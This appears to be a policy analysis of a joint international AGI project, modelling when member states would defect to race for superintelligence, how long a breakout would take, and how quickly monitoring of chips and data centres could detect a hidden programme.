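When the states are level, a state that races alone raises its chance of a safe win from 50 per cent to about 70, but it also creates a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing alone is not worthwhile if a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a win is good. A laggard gains more from racing, so it takes a greater fear of catastrophe to deter it. If the gap is 0.2 and a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a win is good, the leader pauses even though it knows that the laggard will race. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". It suggests that the weaker members of a joint project could be more likely to defect, although they would also take longer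 to break out.

A joint project could change these figures by giving the losers a share of the gains. When the states are level and losing is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, a catastrophe would have to be only half as bad for them to pause (0.8 instead of 1.6). The model differs from a joint project, though, because even a pause ends with one state as the winner, and neither state can punish the other.

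Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence about how a government would act if a decisive advantage were within reach. Rendall and colleagues judge that the current Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

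### Overconfident leaders

A defector may greatly overestimate s. If the true chance of winning is one in ten, a single attempt is a bad bet with the numbers above, whatever the response time. But a government that believes the chance is one in two will still make the attempt unless it expects the others to stop it within 9.7 months.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect mistakes of this kind. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they would count missiles, and the tests that measure them are imprecise. A state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent has already broken into its computers. Two states could therefore each believe they had a good chance of winning.

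More members make this worse, because it takes only one to defect. Rendall and colleagues refer to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome because any one actor can go ahead alone. Suppose defection would be a mistake for each of nine members, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If their errors are independent, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one will make the mistake. In a joint project the errors would be partly shared, since the members would see much of the same research. That lowers the chance that one member alone is wrong, but several could then be wrong together.

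Joint testing could help by showing every member how unreliable the newest systems are, but it could also reveal that a breakout had become feasible. Some leaders may underestimate the technology. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. Such leaders would see little to gain from defecting, but an impressive demonstration could quickly change their minds.

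The formal models give little help in judging how much this matters. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on the benefits and risks, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as fixed and known to both states. Both papers list differing beliefs among the things to add in future work.

### Leaders who expect to lose anyway

A leader who correctly judges the odds to be poor can also defect because staying looks no better. Suppose a member thinks there is an even chance that another member will break out first, leaving it with nothing whether it stayed in the project or defected and failed. Membership is then worth 0.5 to it and failure 0.1. With W = 5, the others have only 2.0 months to stop a bid that would otherwise be certain to win. A single attempt becomes worthwhile if its chance of winning exceeds about one in twelve, instead of one in six.

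Katzke and Futerman give an example of such a gamble. The US believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which the US considers just as bad. A state that cares only about survival will go ahead. The US would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, the threshold is only one in nine. It is much higher in this example because a controlled superintelligence leaves the US as safe as mutual restraint would. Verification that is good enough to meet the table's threshold could easily be too weak to meet this one.

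Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, describe the choice as "risk omnicide or lose" and expect that some officials would take the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar result for firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they would expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

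States have different aims from firms, and a member of a joint project can stay out of the race without giving up everything. But if several members came to expect the project to collapse, each could reason as these firms do. Harsher punishment would do little to stop a member that expected to be ruined anyway. Evidence that no other member was breaking out, or a guaranteed share of the benefits for members that fell behind, would do more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that commitment devices can sometimes help. UChicago Harris gives the example of a firm that convincingly commits to going more slowly, which leads its competitors to slow down too.

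The fear of losing may also be mistaken. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but they warn that American talk of a race could prompt it to start. In a joint project, false rumours that one member has a hidden programme could likewise lead another to begin a real one.

### When a failed bid leaves the defector stronger

A defector whose bid fails may still end up with better chips, a trained staff and copies of the project's research. The other members can take back the hardware more easily than the knowledge. F must therefore include the value of any later attempt as well as the immediate punishment. If the prospect of trying again raises F from 0.2 to 0.6, the longest response time that deters a bid certain to win falls from 4.4 months to 2.3. A member may then defect even if it expects its first attempt to fail.

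The second attempt is harder to deter because the punishment for the first has already taken away most of what the member could lose. Suppose the member's position under sanctions is worth 0.2 to it, and what it learned from the first attempt has cut its average breakout time from 24 months to 12. If the others can do nothing worse to it after a second failure, no response time above zero will deter it. If they can reduce its position to −1, they can deter it by responding within 2.7 months.

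They could give it something to lose by offering to readmit it after a period of good behaviour. But members know of such an offer before they first defect, so failure frightens them less. If the prospect of readmission raised F to 0.6, the response time for the first bid would fall to the same 2.3 months.

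## Estimating how long a defector would need

The response times so far rest on an invented breakout time, usually an average of 24 months. A defector would have to assemble chips and staff, reach the capability it wanted, and turn that capability into military or economic dominance. Most published estimates cover only one of these stages, and they differ by years. They also mostly treat the US and China as rivals with separate programmes. A member of a joint project would already know the project's methods, so it would probably need less time than an outside rival of the same size.

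### Assembling chips and staff

A member that breaks away openly keeps the machines on its own territory, so a leading member could begin training a model almost at once. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, an American national project could gather computing power equal to about 27 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. In 100 days, those machines could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations. That is 300 times what Forethought's draft treaty would let a member use on one model without approval, so the project could pass the treaty's limit in about eight hours.

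The 27 million includes chips that the US would still have to buy, at an average of around $230 billion a year. A project of this size would also need a great deal of electricity. But even a small part of those chips would be enough to break the treaty within days.

China would find it much harder to add chips on its own. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites estimates by another think tank, the Institute for Progress, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the US. If China left a joint project, it would have to rely mainly on the chips it already had.

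A hidden programme needs chips that the other members don't know about. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them. Many of these chips may have gone to ordinary companies, and no treaty gave American inspectors access to Chinese data centres, but the range shows how uncertain a count of another country's chips can be.

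The AI Futures Project made a similar estimate for its Plan A, in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In a supplement on covert projects, it considered a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimated that China could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence, assuming that both governments act competently. The median estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the US discovers the programme later.

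In the branch of the scenario where China runs a covert programme, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* assumes a smaller stock of about 500,000, against 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), in which the blogger Scott Alexander explains the plan, puts the untracked share at 1.5 per cent, just above the top of the supplement's interval. Alexander helped write some of the plan, but he stresses that the post gives only his opinion.

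A quarter of one per cent is 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is not far below Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. As the world's stock of chips grows, the same share supports a larger programme.

Staff are harder to count than chips. A joint project would train some of the people a defector needed, and the defector would need fewer people if AI could do more of the research by itself.

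### Reaching the capability

The AI Futures Project forecasts how long AI would take to get from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, reports the project's forecasts as of October. The medians range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so every forecast gives at least a 10% chance that this stage takes more than three and a half years.

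The case for a fast takeoff is that AI could improve itself without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, better software could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even if the number of chips stayed the same. A shortage of chips would do little to hold back a defector that reached this point.

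This argument applies only after full automation. In July 2026, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that AI companies seemed close to automating their own research, which implies that they had not yet done so. A state that defected before full automation would first have to finish automating AI research, and the forecasts of 9 to 18 months don't include that time. It could take years if the tasks still done by humans turned out to be hard to automate.

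A defector's progress can also speed up a lot during a takeoff. Gan assumes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and that research becomes ten times as productive by the end, for the same computing power. On Gan's scale of capability, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. If the other members extrapolated from the defector's first year, they would greatly overestimate how long they had left.

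### Catching up with a paused leader

A defector may also begin behind the frontier. Gan models a leader and a follower that agree to pause their research, after which the follower secretly resumes. The follower has two ways to progress. It does its own research at a speed *a*, and it learns from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap G, so the follower moves at speed

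a + δG

At first the gap is wide and there is much to learn from the leader. As the follower gets closer, there is less left to learn, until only its own research moves it forward. If *a* stays constant, the time it needs to close the gap is

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose the follower is six months behind, meaning that at its initial speed it would close the gap in six months. If 80 per cent of that speed comes from diffusion, it needs about 12 months. It covers roughly 69 per cent of the distance in the first six months and takes another six to cover the rest, because it slows to a fifth of its initial speed by the end.

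In Gan's full model, *a* also grows. Computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, and better AI makes research more productive. The pause keeps the gap the same, but a follower that waits before defecting starts with more computing power and closes the gap sooner. A follower that starts advancing secretly when the pause begins takes 12 months to reach the leader's level. One that starts 12 months into the pause takes 8.61 months, and one that starts 24 months in takes 5.74 months.

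The follower in this example has far less computing power than the leader. If it has as much as the leader but is still six months behind, and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause. (This is the same number as one of the response times calculated earlier, but only by coincidence.)

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The starting figure of 12 months is an input, taken from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a follower four to eight months behind would need about a year. The model then calculates a fall to 5.74 months after 24 months of pause, which depends on computing power growing during the pause. If the members also stopped adding chips, the follower would need the same time whenever it began. Doubling the length of a full-speed takeoff to 36 months raises the 5.74 figure only to 5.80.

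Members can also lengthen the catch-up time by making it harder to learn from the leader. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, whereas slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Slowing diffusion is difficult in a joint project, however, because its members share research on purpose.

A defector may also overtake the leader only temporarily. In Gan's calibration, a follower that defects at the start of a 36-month pause overtakes a leader that goes on waiting, but the leader is still the first to surpass human experts in every field, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same level and date. The leader restarts with 64 times as much computing power as it had when it paused, and covers in 3.6 months what would originally have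 taken 18. The catch-up times are therefore breakout times only if a temporary lead is decisive, for example because the follower can use it before the leader recovers. Gan assumes that a temporary lead is decisive when calculating how much monitoring an agreement needs.

In a joint project where every member has the latest model, a defector starts level with the others and only has to get decisively ahead. Gan considers this case too, for two countries with equal computing power. The last two columns of the table show how long a defector would need if a decisive lead meant as much progress as a full-speed takeoff makes in its first 12 months, or in all 18.

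| Months of pause before the defection | Follower in the main example | Follower with the leader's computing power | Equal rival, 12-month lead needed | Equal rival, 18-month lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 4.4 months | 12.0 months | 18.0 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 2.37 months | 7.02 months | 11.24 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.22 months | 3.86 months | 6.52 months |

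The equal rivals are the closest match to a member that leaves a joint project openly and keeps all its machines. Such a member could be more dangerous after years of faithful cooperation than on the project's first day, because it could break out using the chips it had accumulated for permitted uses. The AI Futures Project has acknowledged a similar criticism of Plan A, which restricts research but lets the world's stock of chips keep growing.

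### A hidden programme with few chips

A covert programme would have only a small share of a member's chips, which makes it very slow in Plan A. One reader understood the scenario's covert branch to mean that China would surpass human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044, compared with 2031 in an open race. The reader asked why one year of work would take more than ten. The AI Futures Project replied that the covert programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while open AI research in the same scenario uses roughly 100 million. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, likewise reports that China would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with its hidden chips.

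A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace. On that assumption, a programme with one two-hundredth of the computing power would take about 14 years to do what the larger programme does in one.

But the 100 million chips belong to several companies that duplicate much of each other's work. If the right comparison is with one company that has a fifth of them, the covert programme needs only about six years. The calculation also assumes that the hidden stock never grows. If the programme could double it every year, the comparison with the whole industry would give about five years instead of 14. The stock might also shrink. One commenter believed that most chips wear out after about five years of use, and in that case a long programme would need new ones just to maintain its stock.

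Most of the other objections readers raised would shorten the estimate. Plan A makes companies publish their research, so a covert programme could use every improvement they found. The AI Futures Project answered that this is one of the main reasons its plan relies on more chips for progress and tries to hold back better algorithms, since a covert programme can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

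Regulators would then have to keep algorithms from improving too fast. According to a podcast host in the same discussion, Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project agreed that publication alone would not be enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another commenter doubted that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and imagined an understaffed agency deciding whether a new training method counted as a dangerous advance while companies elsewhere were already copying it.

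Somebody could also discover a far more efficient way to build AI. One reader estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million brain-sized models. That would be enough hardware in principle, but the estimate doesn't indicate how soon anybody would find the right algorithm. Another commenter thought such a discovery unlikely without large amounts of computing power, because about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, a small programme would struggle to make the discovery itself, though it could still benefit from one made elsewhere.

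The time needed also depends on what the defector starts with. By 2035 in the scenario, AI at the level of top human experts is in wide use. A reader asked why a covert programme would have to build such a system from scratch when it only needed to "finish the last mile". Plan A keeps the weights of these models secure to prevent this, but a joint project that gave its members copies would lack that protection. A defecting member would still need chips to improve the model, but it could skip the years of work that make the covert branch so slow.

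The estimate of more than a decade seems reasonable for a programme that starts behind, cannot add chips and learns little from others, but a member of a joint project might have none of these disadvantages.

### Turning capability into dominance

Hardly any numerical estimates exist of how long the last stage would take. A defector with the best AI in the world would still have to disarm its rivals, shield itself from their punishments or become so much richer that their resistance no longer mattered.

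Getting richer is probably the slowest route. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. Both rates are far beyond anything in history, but if the two economies started level, the American one would be twice as large after about three years and only about nine times as large after ten. Other members would have time to impose sanctions, build their own AI or attack.

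Growth this fast would also need robots that can build factories and power stations. In the discussion of its scenario, the AI Futures Project argued that if companies are close to automating AI research, they are probably also close to having robots that can do such work. But a commenter with industry experience thought that researchers greatly underestimate the problem. Even folding sheet metal is very hard to automate, and new factories have to wait for permits and raw materials. The commenter expected a robotics company founded today to mature only in about 2040. A government in a hurry could waive the permits, but it would still need materials and machines, so the commenter's doubts about speed seem justified even if the robots arrive early.

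The military route might be quicker. A defector could use its AI to break into other states' computers or to find and disable their weapons. Fearon's objection that nobody can rehearse an attack on a nuclear power under real conditions is a reason to expect a delay or a failed attempt. But a defector that only wanted to protect its data centres from sabotage could be safe from most punishments long before it could disarm anyone.

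A build-up of chip factories, robots and drones would be hard to hide. One commenter expected other states to notice it and bomb a covert programme, even if they had missed the research. But the same commenter thought Plan A made dominance easier, because it leaves the world full of data centres and robots that a defector with better AI could try to take over. If states dismantled the chip industry instead, there would be much less to seize.

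The AI Futures Project had the opposite worry, that after such a dismantling a covert programme with 100,000 chips might gain a real strategic advantage because nobody else would have advanced AI. Under Plan A, the same programme would matter little because the others would have powerful AI of their own. This is a reason for a joint project to let members keep capable AI for their defence, even though doing so gives each of them a better starting point for defection.

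### Short, medium and long breakouts

The table combines the stages into three cases. The figures for chips and capability are loosely based on the estimates above, and those for dominance are guesses. The last column applies the earlier formula, with C = 1, W = 5 and F = 0.2, to a bid that is certain to win unless the others stop it.

| Case | Chips and staff | Capability | Dominance | Average breakout time | Longest response time that deters |
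|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: a leading member leaves openly after about three years of pause | none | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months | 1.1 months |
| Medium: a well-equipped member leaves early in the pause | 3 months | 12 months | 9 months | 24 months | 4.4 months |
| Long: a member with under 1 per cent of the world's chips works in secret | 1 year | 9 years | 2 years | 12 years | 26 months |

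The short case requires AI that can disable or deter rivals almost immediately, without new factories or armies. It is the least likely of the three on present evidence, but a government that believed in it would act on that belief. The long case could become much shorter if the member copied the project's model or someone found a more efficient algorithm.

As before, the response times are based on the assumption that a win arrives at a constant rate. They would be about twice as long if the breakout had two equal stages.

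If a member worked in secret for years and the others noticed nothing until it left openly, they would have only the last few months of the breakout to respond.

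## Estimating how soon a hidden defection would be noticed

The other members would know on the first day if a member left the project openly, but they can detect a hidden programme only through signals such as missing chips or an unexplained power load, most of which can also have innocent causes. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, where players can't see each other's actions, only signals that depend partly on those actions and partly on chance.

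### Punishing on doubtful evidence

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter model a cartel whose firms agree to limit their output but cannot see how much the others produce. Each firm sees only the market price, which tends to fall when a firm cheats but also falls when demand is weak. The firms agree that whenever the price drops below a set level, they will all stop limiting their output for a fixed number of periods and then limit it again.

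In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but fight the price war anyway, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. If members of a joint AGI project relied on doubtful signals of defection, they too would sometimes have to punish a member that had probably done nothing wrong.

A small extension of the earlier repeated game shows how expensive this can be. A player gets 4 for defecting alone, 3 while both keep the rules and 2 during punishment. Suppose an alarm goes off with probability b in a round when somebody defects, and with probability a in a round when nobody does. If every alarm leads to permanent punishment, keeping the rules pays whenever

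δ ≥ 1/(1 + b − 2a)

With perfect monitoring (b = 1, a = 0), the minimum is the familiar ½. If alarms catch half of all defections and go off in a tenth of rounds without a defection, the minimum rises to 0.77. If an alarm is at least half as likely in a round without a defection as in a round with one, no amount of patience is enough.

False alarms also make the agreement less valuable to players who never cheat. With a δ of 0.9, keeping the rules is worth 30 under perfect monitoring, and permanent punishment is worth 20. With the imperfect alarm, keeping the rules is worth 25.3, because cooperation ends after ten rounds on average. Temporary punishment, as in Green and Porter's cartel, loses less of this value. Five rounds of punishment are enough to deter defection here, and the agreement is then worth 27.3. A project with several members could do better still if the evidence pointed to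 one of them, since the others could punish that member and keep cooperating with each other.

Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti generalised this approach in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990). They divide a player's payoff into what it gets now and what it can expect afterwards, given the signal everyone has seen. A promise or threat about the future is credible only if the players could sustain that future. One can therefore find the sustainable payoffs by starting with every feasible payoff and repeatedly discarding those that depend on futures the players could not sustain.

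They also show that players do not need moderate penalties. After each signal, the players can move straight to one of the extremes of what is sustainable, which in a symmetric cartel means the best or the worst future available. How much the threat of punishment after a doubtful signal can deter therefore depends on how bad the worst available future is for the defector, and that future is not very bad if the defector may soon be beyond punishment.

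### Waiting for better evidence

Slower information can sometimes help, as Abreu, Paul Milgrom and Pearce showed in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991). The same imperfect alarm illustrates why. If cheating brings a gain of 1 per round and raises the chance of an alarm from 10 to 50 per cent, a penalty of 2.5 deters it, ignoring discounting. Innocent players then lose an average of 0.25 per round to false alarms.

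Suppose the players learn the results of two rounds together and punish only if both rounds produced an alarm. The chance of punishing innocent players over the two rounds falls to 1 per cent. Cheating in one of the rounds raises that chance by only four percentage points, so the penalty has to be 25, but innocent players lose an average of 0.25 over the two rounds combined instead of 0.25 in each. The results have to stay secret until the end, because a player who knew that the first round had passed without an alarm could cheat safely in the second.

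This works only if the penalty can still harm the defector when the results arrive. A defector with an average breakout time of 24 months has a 22 per cent chance of winning within six months. With the payoffs used before (C = 1, W = 5 and F = 0.2), a member defects if its chance of winning is more than one in six. Reports every six months would therefore fail to deter a member that defected just after a report, even if the reports were always right and the others could respond at once. Waiting also requires a much harsher penalty, which the members may not be able to impose.

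### How soon the others must find out

The earlier formula for the response time assumed a fixed detection lag, but in practice a discovery could come at any time. Suppose that discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, while a win arrives at rate λ. If the others could stop the defector as soon as they found out, the chance that it won first would be

λ/(λ + m)

To keep the chance of breakout before detection at one in six or less, the detection rate m must be at least five times the breakout rate λ. If breakout takes 24 months on average, the average detection lag can be at most 4.8 months. If the other members need time to respond after detection, the lag must be even shorter.

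| Time from discovery until the others stop the defector | Longest average detection lag that deters |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 months |
| 1 month | 3.6 months |
| 2 months | 2.5 months |
| 3 months | 1.4 months |
| 4 months | 0.4 months |

If the response were immediate, the limit would be 1.2 months for the short breakout in the previous section and about 29 months for the long one.

### What members would pay for monitoring

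Better monitoring costs more, and members may refuse to pay for enough to deter defection. *Agreements Have a Clock* models this with two countries that are considering a pause in AI development. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly continue.

If one country secretly continues its programme, evidence of this turns up at random, at a rate that depends on how much monitoring the two countries have bought. If the evidence arrives within a certain window, the other country restarts its own programme and both race. For a breakout by the follower, that window is the time the follower needs to catch up. After that, the breakout has already succeeded and the other country can no longer respond.

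In Gan's baseline, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A successful breakout is worth 3.2. Breaking out secretly therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other country discovers it in time, so a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. For a window of w months, this requires a rate of

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w

At the start of the pause, the follower's window is 12 months, so monitoring has to produce 0.0319 findings per month, or about one every 31 months. That rate makes a breakout a bad bet on average, but a country that tries one anyway, perhaps out of overconfidence, still succeeds 68 per cent of the time.

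The countries' gain from cooperating limits what they will spend on monitoring. Pausing is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and with Gan's assumed costs, neither will pay for more than 0.0556 findings per month. Even at that rate, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries would pay for.

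As computing power grows during the pause, the window shrinks, and the countries need more monitoring to deter a breakout. In month 18.9 the window falls to 6.89 months, and the required monitoring costs exactly as much as the countries gain from cooperating. By month 24 they could still deter a breakout, but both would rather race, because the pause would be worth only 0.7 to each after paying for monitoring, and racing would be worth 1.

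The next table gives the last month in which the pause can hold, depending on the cost of monitoring and how long a country needs to restart its programme after a finding.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | never | never | never |

The pause is due to last 36 months. In the best case, the game stops applying after month 31.8 because the pause would end before a breakout could succeed.

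Rivals of similar strength have less time. If two equal countries need a lead of 12 months' full-speed progress to win, the pause can hold until month 12.4. If a lead of six months' progress is enough, they can never agree at the baseline cost. Faster growth in computing power also shortens the time. When it doubles every three months instead of six, the date in the main example falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

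An agreement can also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so the countries will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to break out. The requirement extends the date from 18.9 to 25.5.

These dates assume that the risks of a race are fairly mild. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a leader that discovers a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once more safety research has made a race less dangerous. At the baseline cost, the pause can therefore hold only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

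A treaty's standard for detecting a breakout has to get stricter as the pause goes on. Discovering a breakout within a year is soon enough at the start, but a follower that breaks out 12 months into the pause needs only 8.61 months to catch up. Discovering that breakout ten months later would meet a one-year standard but be too late.

The figure of 32 per cent is low because a successful breakout in Gan's example is worth only 28 per cent more than cooperating. With C = 1, W = 5 and F = 0.2, the chance of timely discovery would have to be 83 per cent, which would take 4.7 times as many findings per month over the same window. Gan chose the payoffs and costs as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts. The cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the risk that inspectors learn military or commercial secrets.

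In a joint project with several members, there would have to be enough monitoring to deter the member that is hardest to deter. The amount would be limited by what the member with the least to gain was willing to pay for, unless others paid part of its share. Members could save money by sharing what they found, but each might then leave the others to pay for the search.

### What faster monitoring achieves

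In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn after a random delay that a rival has stopped development, whereas members of a joint project need to learn that somebody has secretly resumed it. The model in *Racing to Ruin* is therefore more relevant to states deciding whether to begin a pause than to catching a defector later. The maximum lag in the economists' other paper is a closer match, because the firms there hide their progress.

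If firms observe each other instantly, neither develops its technology beyond the level at which it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if monitoring is imperfect but fast enough, the firms exceed this level by only a limited amount on average. Halving the average monitoring delay at least halves the proven upper limit on this excess. A firm that waits for its rival to stop first gains only a brief lead before the rival's stop becomes known, while the race harms both firms for as long as it continues. The proof assumes, among other things, that a rival's progress keeps hurting a firm however advanced the technology becomes.

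How quickly a defection must be noticed depends partly on the risk of disaster. In one of their examples, the firms can race forever in equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. If the risk were twice as high, their formula would raise that limit to 35, because racing would be less attractive.

In the same example, faster monitoring backfires between distrustful firms over a wide range of delays. When each firm thinks its rival is very unlikely ever to stop, the equilibrium in which both stop at once disappears once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6. Between those values, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium.

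### What monitoring could detect

Members can verify some parts of a joint project much more easily than others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that agreements to pool AI resources are verifiable today. An international institution normally gives its members enough information to check that nobody is misusing what they have contributed. They think rules about what data centres may compute are not verifiable yet, but could be after five years of serious effort.

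The second task is harder because two data centres can look alike from outside while doing very different work. Harack and colleagues propose installing verification hardware in data centres and building a facility that all parties trust to check sensitive information without revealing it. Rules for AI in weapons would remain difficult to verify even after five years, partly because no military wants others to examine its systems.

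These measures only work at sites the other members know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider finding undeclared programmes the weakest part of current proposals. They divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible even as dangerous AI requires fewer chips, but hidden facilities get harder to find as they become smaller.

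*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much access they require. Some need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, some need its permission, and others depend on rules for the hardware. Access also affects how quickly a defection would be noticed, since a state can delay inspections that need its consent but not satellite surveillance.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These data centres stand out because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility.

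A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors could find a load of that size in electricity records. It would also be unusually steady, since most commercial buildings use less power at night. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so inspectors would have to visit to be sure. The performance per watt of new chips also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with new chips and the same power supply could do about four times as much computing after three years.

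Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. They think further work could identify many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. But Epoch had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular facilities. A treaty would give inspectors better records than Epoch has. According to Astral Codex Ten, customer records from Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC should help reduce the untracked share to the 1.5 per cent mentioned earlier.

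*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting suspected sites and asking the makers of specialised data-centre equipment what they have sold and to whom. Inspectors could also check the plans of declared data centres for rooms that might hold extra machines, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

Spies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers could reveal a programme's purpose, which images and power records cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programmes and records of each chip's movements could work even against a programme that used relatively small clusters.

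Knowing that a data centre exists may not be enough to detect a defection. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even after a perfect analysis of a site, it may not know who is using the machines or how much. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring other countries' AI computing, which suggests that their present ones are inadequate.

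### How long detection could take

These assessments mostly deal with what monitoring could find and give little idea of how soon. For inspections of known sites, a simple calculation helps. Suppose inspectors visit every k months, and a visit reveals an existing breach with probability q. If the breach begins at a random time between visits, the average detection lag is

k(1/q − ½)

If visits take place every six months and each has an even chance of revealing the breach, the average lag before detection is nine months. That is too slow for an average breakout time of 24 months. Monthly visits with the same chance of success would cut the lag to 1.5 months, leaving the other members almost three months to respond. Continuous monitoring could be faster still, but Astral Codex Ten estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away.

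The equipment may be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, report that it would initially cost less than 10 billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If that is right, the main obstacle is probably governments' reluctance to show foreign inspectors what they are doing.

The lag in detecting an undeclared site depends on when somebody first suspects it. A slow programme is more likely to be discovered because it has to stay hidden for longer. If the others had a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each year, the chance of discovery over ten years would be 89 per cent. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

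A commenter disagreed, arguing that China could gain from the deal because it slowed the US, whether or not the covert project succeeded. This is a good reason for China to sign, but it doesn't explain why China would risk the deal by cheating.

### How often an alarm would be wrong

Faster detection usually means acting on weaker evidence, and real monitoring would sometimes accuse innocent members. Gan's model leaves out this problem because every finding in it is true. If few members cheat, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false accusations than true ones.

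Nuclear inspections offer some rough numbers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes that each of ten states has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret weapons programme, and cites IAEA assessments that give a detection probability of about 90 per cent. Suppose that monitoring in a joint AGI project also caught 90 per cent of violators each year and wrongly accused 2 per cent of innocent members. If 0.5 per cent of members were cheating, only 18 per cent of alarms would be genuine. A project with nine honest members would have a 42 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over three years.

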